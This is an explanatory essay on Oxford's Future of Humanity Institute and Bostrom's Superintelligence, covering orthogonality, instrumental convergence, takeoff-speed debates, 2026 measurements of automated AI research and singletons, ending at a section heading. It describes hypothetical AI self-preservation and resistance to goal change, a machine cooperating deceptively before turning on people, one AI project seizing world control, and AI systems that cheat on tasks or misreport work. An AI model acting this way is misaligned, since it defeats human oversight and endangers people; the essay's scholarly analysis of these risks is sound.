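# The Future of Humanity Institute and Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence: how they framed AI risk and what lasted

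## The institute, the book and its central argument

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and what could cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is the institute's best-known work. It discusses superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and the danger that the first such machine would destroy humanity or take control of humanity's future. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and helped bring that danger into public debate.

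### From human enhancement to AI

FHI began as a three-year project. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford a very large sum in 2005 for research on the problems of the century, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom learnt of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and put his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner.

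The fullest account of what followed is the institute's own final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg, a researcher who joined in January 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and its judgments of FHI's successes need confirmation from another source where one exists. It is still the best record of staffing and dates.

In the early years FHI employed three salaried researchers besides the director. Their main subject was the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available, including European Union funding for a project from 2006 to 2008. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the group produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's purposes. The group also worked on several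 other topics, including AI. A workshop in 2007 led to a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's functional structure into software. In 2008 a conference and an essay collection on global catastrophic risks brought together people who had been studying asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology separately.

By 2010 the staff had concluded that enhancement would matter little in the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. The academic debate about enhancement had also settled into fixed positions. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, moved to the centre of the institute's work, and AI soon took up the largest share of that work. Ough connects this shift with a slump in AI research ending in the early 2010s. By Sandberg's dates, it began slightly earlier, since Bostrom was already working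 on the subject in 2009.

Sandberg describes the institute as a greenhouse. The staff looked for an important question that few academics were studying, worked on it until they could show that progress was possible, organised workshops and research agendas, drew able people in, and then left the field to others. AI governance is the clearest case. A programme that began at FHI in 2017 grew into its largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. Enhancement fits less well, because the institute mostly moved on from it. Sandberg also wrote his description in 2024, when the results were known. In FHI's first progress report, of April 2006, Bostrom described only the first half of this process, an "opportunistic research agenda" aimed at questions that were open to analysis and where new insights would bring the greatest benefit. The staff may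 therefore have recognised only afterwards that they had a habit of handing topics on.

Researchers at the institute did not have to teach. Their contracts ran for two or three years, and the institute offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of them. It could therefore hire researchers whose success was uncertain and part with those who did not fit. Its staff peaked at around 40 just before the 2020 pandemic.

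### The chapter that took over

In 2009 Bostrom started to write a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew into a separate research project and eventually replaced the rest of the book. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and produced papers in parallel. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript among attendees. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical research on AI safety. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines, and these later became a chapter of the book.

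The book's three parts follow its subtitle. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, summarises them as how superintelligence might come about, why the result would by default be catastrophic, and what people could do to prevent that. In its simplest form, the argument of the first two parts has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligent machines are possible.
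2. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Many different final goals imply the same subgoals, such as survival and the acquisition of resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. The first superintelligent system might become too powerful for anyone to stop.
5. Therefore, unless its makers take great care over its goals, the outcome may be an existential catastrophe.

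### Why superintelligence might be possible

One of Bostrom's main reasons for thinking superintelligence is possible is that computers have advantages over brains. Engineers can copy and edit a program and give it more memory and processors. Another reason is that there are several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and genetic enhancement, although he considered AI the most plausible. Designing machines is also intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. Bostrom puts little weight on the history of economic growth, but he quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the age of hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming society and 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of that size would mean a doubling about every two weeks.

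Brundage cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that exponentially growing complexity might one day stop AI from advancing, just as it may limit human intelligence. Computers would then be as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge, but would go no further. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

### Goals and subgoals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have all of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some marginal exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals,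 and an intelligent machine that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection from moral philosophy is that a sufficiently intelligent being would understand what is right and that this understanding would move it to act accordingly. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on this. It also works if strong standing desires can override any motivation that moral beliefs provide, or if a being can be highly intelligent without having such beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be an impeccable planner. A powerful system's abilities matter more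 for predicting its behavior than whether it counts as rational.

This reply holds, but defining intelligence only as skill with means makes the thesis close to true by definition. The thesis establishes that a superintelligence with alien goals could exist, but how probable such a machine is depends on how people build it. Bostrom separately claims that a machine that only calculates the decimals of pi would probably be easier to make than one with human values. The paper offers little support for this claim. In much of the book's later discussion of how to give a machine its goals, Bostrom tries to deal with the difficulty of giving it human values.

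The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help with so many final goals in so many situations. Bostrom names five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists next year it can keep working towards its goal. It also has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it. The other three aims are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which are useful for nearly everything. Even an agent with a small goal can end up seeking a lot of resources. A machine given the task of making 32 paperclips could finish them and then use further resources to check the count again and again, as long as its goal gave it nothing better to do.

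He gives exceptions for these too. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own; Bostrom notes that the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has attached itself to a rock. Competitors of similar strength may already hold all the resources within reach, and he admits that such competitors complicate the thesis in ways nobody fully understood. A superintelligence's behaviour could still be hard to foresee, since an agent that predictably seeks resources may find unpredictable ways of getting them. Bostrom supports the thesis by reasoning about imagined agents, and his paper reports no experiments.

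Together, the two theses imply that a machine does not necessarily become benevolent as it becomes intelligent, and that even one with a harmless-sounding goal might not leave people alone, because they could interfere with its plans and are made of matter it could use. Good behavior would not show that a machine was safe, since it might cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal, then turn on people when it expected to do better without them.

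### From subgoals to catastrophe

A weak machine with these subgoals would do little harm. Humans also want to survive and acquire things, but laws and rivals restrain most of them. The argument therefore needs the premise that a superintelligence could become too powerful to restrain, which Bostrom held long before the book. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful" because of its intellect and the technologies it could develop. In *Superintelligence*, he describes a single AI project that gets far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book as a set of named premises and gives a strong version of this one, in which the system has the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under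 its control. Hanson and other early critics challenged this part of the argument, which depends on how fast a leading project could improve its system and whether the rest of the world could keep up.

The word "default" in the conclusion means what happens if nobody takes special care. Brundage compares the machine to a genie that does what people asked for, not what they wish they had asked for. He repeats Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

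Careful readers disagree about how strong Bostrom's conclusion is. Brundage takes him to argue that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic. Betz reads him as arguing that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosive growth in machine intelligence, and that such growth is itself only a serious possibility. Bostrom's chapter title is a question, "Is the default outcome doom?" The premises support Betz's reading better. Orthogonality concerns what could exist, and the premise about power concerns what might happen. Together they are enough to justify research and caution, but not to derive a probability of disaster.

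### What the book did not claim

Brundage wrote in 2015 that the point of *Superintelligence* was that keeping superintelligent machines safe is a hard enough problem to deserve serious research even if they are decades away. He complained that newspaper articles missed this point when they tried to refute the book by citing the limits of existing AI. The book did not claim that such machines were near. Scientific American's review, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, describes the book as dealing with what happens after strong machine intelligence arrives.

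Bostrom was more cautious than the experts he cited about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. He combined several surveys that asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thought a 10 per cent chance that no such machine would exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low.

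The same respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick succession was more likely than they did, and he also gave higher odds to an extremely good or extremely bad outcome. Because he gave real weight to an extremely good outcome, the book does not predict certain doom, and his argument does not require a machine that hates people.

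### Predecessors, and the question of influence

Most parts of the book's argument were older than the book. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Stephen Omohundro published two papers in 2008 on the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom calls them pioneering and says that the same idea underlies his own thesis, though he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. His example is that people have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns but no drive to do so. Bostrom also drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on AI and a speaker at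 FHI's 2008 conference, who had warned against imagining machines with human motives and suggested that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is small compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

Bostrom's main contribution was to organize the subject. According to Brundage, the earlier literature consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists, and *Superintelligence* was clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of it. Such a book can also set an agenda by influencing which questions people work on, even if they reject its conclusions. For example, a computer scientist might find the idea of an all-powerful first machine absurd but start to study how to control AI systems after reading about it. Brundage comes close to being another example, since he considers the dispute over a rapid intelligence explosion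 unsettled but still concludes that the possibility deserves research now.

Sales and famous admirers are poor evidence of agenda-setting, since they show only that the work attracted attention. Stronger evidence would be researchers, funders or officials changing what they worked on or funded after contact with FHI or the book, supported by their own statements, hiring or grants. Borrowed terms and questions in later research programmes and official papers are also some evidence, though the same terms were circulating among Yudkowsky's readers. It is hardest to establish what would have happened anyway, because surprising advances in AI during the 2010s gave people a reason to worry that was independent of FHI. Sandberg writes that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building the fields.

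## How quickly machines would pass from human level to superintelligence

The claim that a machine could become too powerful for anyone to stop depends heavily on how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a transition Bostrom calls the takeoff. Governments and rival developers could adjust during a takeoff that lasted a century, but in one that lasted an afternoon they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom argues in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* that a long takeoff is improbable, and this remains one of the book's most disputed claims.

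### Three speeds and an equation

Bostrom separates how long the takeoff lasts from when it starts. Someone could expect human-level machines only in the distant future and still think they would become superintelligent within days. He defines the takeoff as starting when a machine roughly matches one adult with the ordinary tools of a developed country in 2014, and ending when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined.

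A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It could be over before anyone noticed, and people could do little more than trigger a plan they had made in advance. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but they would have to rely on existing institutions and security systems because they could not build new ones in time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and replace policies that fail.

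Bostrom concedes that the slow version looks like the natural guess. The agricultural revolution took centuries or millennia and the industrial revolution took decades or centuries, so a transformation within days has no precedent. He nevertheless concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely, although he could not exclude a slow one. His reasoning starts from an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

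Bostrom's equation sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that people or machines put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system through that effort. Progress can therefore speed up because more or better researchers work on the system, or because the work gets easier. Bostrom gives no units for these quantities and calls the equation merely qualitative. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, labels it true by definition. Predicting the speed of the transition also requires a claim about how effort and difficulty change near human level.

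### Why the work might get easier

Bostrom thinks most ways of raising intelligence are hard. Better nutrition has already delivered its large gains in all but the poorest countries. Genetic enhancement takes effect only as children grow up. Despite people's vast efforts to make organisations more efficient, humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. He expects machine intelligence to be easier to raise, mainly because of what he calls overhangs, existing resources that a machine could suddenly put to use.

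A hardware overhang would exist if, when programmers wrote human-level software, the world already had enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. How easily a project could scale up would depend on how much hardware its program originally needed. Bostrom estimated that if the program ran on a single PC, the project could increase its computing power by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, whereas a program that needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to copy.

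A content overhang is knowledge that people have already written down. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. At first it might solve problems no better than an adult, because it would know so little. Within a few weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress, and it would then be at least weakly superintelligent.

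The algorithms might also improve abruptly. If a single missing insight had held up human-level AI while everything else was ready, the breakthrough could carry a machine from below human level to far above it. Bostrom also described an AI with one part that uses specialised tricks and another that reasons generally. As long as the specialised part gives better answers, improvements to the general part do not show in the machine's performance. Once the general part overtakes it, performance starts to climb quickly without any extra effort. He admitted that the difficulty of algorithmic progress was hard to predict, but his argument did not need it to be easy if hardware and content could produce the rapid rise instead.

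### The crossover

In Bostrom's account, the speed of the transition also depends on how much effort goes into improving the machine. When it reaches human level, its developers and the wider world of chipmakers and computer scientists still do most of this work. Bostrom expected their effort to grow, since a promising project attracts money and staff. Later the system might reach the crossover, the point beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself. Each gain in its ability then also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

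Projects rarely come close to the crossover. In Grace's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but it could take a very long time to matter. Google would get nearer to the crossover only if its products did most of its employees' work.

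### A worked example

Even past the crossover, the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose that a system supplies all the effort to improve itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence (O = I). Its intelligence starts at 1, and a constant k, which sets the time scale, is one year. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence changes and R is recalcitrance.

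| Assumption about recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Intelligence after t years | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rises with intelligence (R = kI) | Linear | 1 + t | 9 years | 999 years |
| It stays constant (R = k) | Exponential | e^t | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| It falls as intelligence rises (R = k/I) | Faster than exponential | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 years | just under 1 year |

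All three systems do all their own research, yet one takes almost a thousand years to reach a level that another reaches within a year. Fully automating AI research therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, intelligence would become infinite after exactly one year, which is impossible, so that row's assumption must fail before then.

Bostrom's own numerical example resembles the bottom row. He supposes that a roughly constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, as chips and software together had done in the past. This requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to capability. Once the system reaches the crossover, it adds its own effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was then. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and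 notes that physical limits would eventually stop this growth.

Bostrom's example is less typical of technology than it looks, because past research effort was not constant. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep up steady growth. If effort was growing, recalcitrance fell more slowly than Bostrom supposes in his example. He also assumes there that doubling capability doubles research effort, which is the link these economists find hardest to measure.

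### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The longest argument about this question came before the book. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could "go foom", their term for a sudden local explosion in ability. They argued mostly in blog essays and also held a live session at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

Hanson asked why the same reasoning did not apply to every tool that helps people make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer, had proposed using computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools, and no explosion followed. Yudkowsky answered that earlier tools had not changed the human brain, which did the inventing, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the inventor. He estimated that getting from the critical point to superintelligence would take weeks or less.

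Hanson repeated his objection when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the whole economy, but found it implausible that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve its software faster than everyone else put together. In his view, intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made modules, so improving it would take thousands of separate innovations. He compared Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen a choice of overall design make a huge difference.

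By 2026 the evidence was mixed. Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow, since AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. These systems also learned many skills through general training methods, which fits poorly with his view that engineers must perfect modules one at a time. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in AI algorithms has depended on growing computing power, which fits his belief that good software ideas usually have to wait for cheaper hardware. No single project has yet pulled far ahead of all the others, though this doesn't settle how much a lead would be worth.

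### Had developers already used up the easy gains?

Grace rewrote Bostrom's chapter as ten numbered steps and concluded that its case for a faster takeoff over a slower one was weak. She added that Bostrom's conclusion might still be true.

Her main complaint about recalcitrance was that developers would probably use up the overhangs on the way to human level. A machine that reads at enormous speed would surely have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well, and a project that could buy more computers cheaply would already have bought them. Participants in the reading group replied that a machine's ability to use such resources might jump at some threshold, below which it might not be able to read at all. They also noticed that this reply leaves the jump itself unexplained.

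She accepted that a machine near human level would attract interest, but not that the added effort would be enough to make one project rival the rest of the world. Effort on various technologies rises all the time without that result. The one case she checked was renewable energy. Government funding rose sharply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the trends in the measures of technical progress she looked at hardly changed, and some were almost straight lines. Bostrom had offered no measured case, though she knew that hers alone could not establish a rule.

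The idea of a single missing insight has also held up poorly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on an online forum, calls it "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow but steady AI research and the complexity of human intelligence. Progress has been much faster since then, but it has come through successive models. In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that take seconds, and by 2026 the best ones handled tasks that take human experts hours or days.

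That comparison comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their evidence supports Grace on content. AI developers have relied heavily on internet text for years, and the supply is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. A machine that reaches human level now will therefore have no large store of new text to learn from.

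Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at research and if they cost about as much to run as current ones. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. So part of Bostrom's hardware overhang survives, but the chips are already busy with other work, much of it research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. A company that used its chips to run millions of artificial researchers would have fewer left for their experiments.

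### Benthall's attempt at a refutation

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, went further than Grace and tried to show that the chance of an explosion was negligible. He started from Bostrom's equation and let recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence. Growth then settles towards a constant rate instead of exploding, as in the top row of the table. He suggests recalcitrance might rise this way because a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one.

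Bostrom discusses diminishing returns and says that a fast takeoff could occur even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that effort grew quickly enough, so Benthall is wrong to claim that he never mentions rising recalcitrance. Recalcitrance also might not rise in strict proportion to intelligence. If it grew with the square root of intelligence instead, the system in the worked example would reach 10 after about 4.3 years, closer to the exponential case (2.3 years) than to the linear one (9 years).

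The more original part of Benthall's argument concerns prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. He models a machine that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of data. Such a machine could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing these without data. Or it could get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall infers that a machine cannot get much smarter by rewriting its own code, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

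But a limit does not slow a machine that is still far from it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benthall expected this kind of software gain to run out. His point about data has held up better, but it applies more in some fields than in others. An AI that works on AI can change a program, run it and see at once whether it got better, while in biology it would often have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

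### When "slow" means moderate

Later critics focused more on what would come before an intelligence explosion than on denying that one would happen. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely decent at it, and that this weaker system will already be changing the world.

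Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. A doubling of world output in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas in 2014 Hanson put the economy's doubling time at about fifteen years. If the one-year doubling followed soon afterwards, the whole transition could take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. However, Christiano measures world output and Bostrom measures the ability of the most advanced machine. The economy could in principle accelerate over several years while one machine passes from human level to superintelligence within a week near the end. Still, someone who expects a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense and someone who expects a "moderate" one in Bostrom's may expect much the same events.

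Ben Garfinkel of FHI made a related criticism in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the classic arguments had received surprisingly little scrutiny given how many careers they had changed. They tended to involve a jump from fairly modest systems to one very general and powerful machine. If abilities arrive piecemeal, developers will meet weaker versions of the dangerous behaviour first and have a chance to learn from them. Garfinkel did not conclude that people should stop working on AI safety.

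Both criticisms weaken the case for a fast takeoff more than the case for a moderate one. Recent writers who take an intelligence explosion seriously mostly have months or years in mind. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error", which is close to how Bostrom described a moderate takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so claims about how likely an intelligence explosion is can mean very different things.

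### How much AI research machines already do

There was hardly any evidence on this point in 2014, but by 2026 AI companies were publishing figures. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that the model completes the work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But Anthropic's measurements showed no sustained twofold acceleration.

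The two findings are compatible. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. On the same assumptions, machines would have to do half the work to double the pace. The real relationship is messier, because AI also helps people with the remaining tasks, and machines may do some jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. But the calculation shows how the tasks left to people come to limit the overall speed. By this measure Anthropic had also not reached anything like Bostrom's crossover, since people still led most of the research.

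Chan and colleagues collected further examples. AI systems have outperformed human experts at solving one AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging problems that experienced people could solve in hours or days.

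Most of these figures come from companies that benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, and outsiders cannot easily check them. They also show why it is hard to apply Bostrom's diagram, in which a single line crosses a human baseline. If a system beats experts at one research task but fails at another, there is no obvious moment when its takeoff begins. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking the automation of AI research directly. They regard its effect on the pace of research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

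### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A feedback loop leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. Cunningham and colleagues express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. They ask how much faster researchers and machines would discover new algorithmic improvements if existing algorithms became 1 per cent more efficient, with the same human labour and computing power. If the answer is more than 1 per cent, growth accelerates without outside help. At exactly 1 per cent it stays exponential, and below that it gradually fades. The rows of the worked example have elasticities of 0, 1 and 2, from top to bottom.

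To see where AI stands, the economists multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research** compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, which gives a value of 1.
- **The response of capabilities to better algorithms** is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- **The response of research effort to more capable models** is the great unknown.

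The product exceeds 1 only if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports from engineers imply about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which puts the product at roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, but see signs that the feedback is getting stronger.

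The economists stress that this calculation is rough. Engineers' estimates of the gain in their own productivity range from 1.4 to 2 times in one survey to around 4 times in a document from Anthropic. Companies do not publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the economists assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

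Other estimates of the return to research suggest the opposite. Chan and colleagues rely on a study of three subfields of AI, which found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In the economists' formula, these values would give a product between about 0.7 and 1.1. The two groups did not design their estimates to be combined, so the result should not count as a forecast, but it does show that a plausible change in one poorly measured number can move AI across the threshold.

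Chan and colleagues use these values for the period after full automation, when AI systems do all the research. If the return stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years, and a year's worth of advances at the present pace would take about five weeks. But researchers might need more computing power for their experiments as the largest models grow. If that need grows in proportion to model size, the limited data available suggest that software progress alone could not produce an explosion. Some tasks might also remain hard to automate. Bengio, one of the co-authors, had once suspected that growing complexity might stop AI from advancing past human level. The paper does not settle that doubt, but he and his colleagues consider an explosion likely enough to call for urgent preparation.

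An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI greatly improves some parts of the process and the neglected parts then limit overall progress. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Or AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where it can check its answers quickly, without getting much better at other useful work. Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as one quantity, so it cannot represent this case.

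*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If the number is above 1, small improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. A system can cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and AI can also progress rapidly without crossing it, so neither a quiet month nor an impressive new model is decisive evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed.

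Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates AI's ability to do more kinds of research tasks from its efficiency at tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other. He estimates that the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough, while efficiency is very close to the threshold. When he ran the model many times with different plausible values, a software-driven explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and is better read as a sign that the question cannot yet be settled from the data. Some forecasters have been more confident. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027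 After All".

### What cannot be hurried

The writer Kevin Kelly argued against Bostrom that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested a version of this idea in simulations where artificial agents searched for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. An agent that Luuk counts as superintelligent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as an ordinary one. When each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting.

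The modest advantage follows largely from how Luuk set up the model. He defines intelligence as the probability of choosing the best hypothesis and sets it at 10 per cent for the ordinary agent and 90 per cent for the superintelligent one, so the advantage can never exceed a factor of nine. His agents also cannot invent a quicker test, as a clever scientist would try to do. The simulations make it plausible that a superintelligence would need time to develop new medicines or machines. They are much weaker evidence against a takeoff in software, and Luuk treats purely digital work as the main exception.

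But digital work has delays too. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. A takeoff of minutes or days would therefore have to come from improving an existing model, running more copies of it, or finding algorithms that make training dramatically shorter. Developers already improve finished models somewhat, but nobody knows how far this can go. If each large step still requires a new training run, a takeoff with several steps will last at least months, which puts it in Bostrom's moderate class.

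## Whether one project would end up in charge of the world

Even a very rapid takeoff could leave power divided if several companies or countries went through it together. Bostrom thought that one project might instead gain a large enough lead in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. A project that used this advantage could establish a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

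### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency two main powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

A singleton does not need a ruler. If all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton, provided it led the whole world to act together. He also imagines a machine that guarantees security but is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

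Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He extrapolated from the progression from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance and AI might further this trend, while cryptography might make centralised control harder. The hypothesis has no deadline and includes peaceful routes. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and countries might go further after another catastrophe. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no AI project ever gained a decisive advantage. The book's fifth chapter is about the narrower possibility that one project forms a singleton through its lead in AI.

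### From a lead to world control

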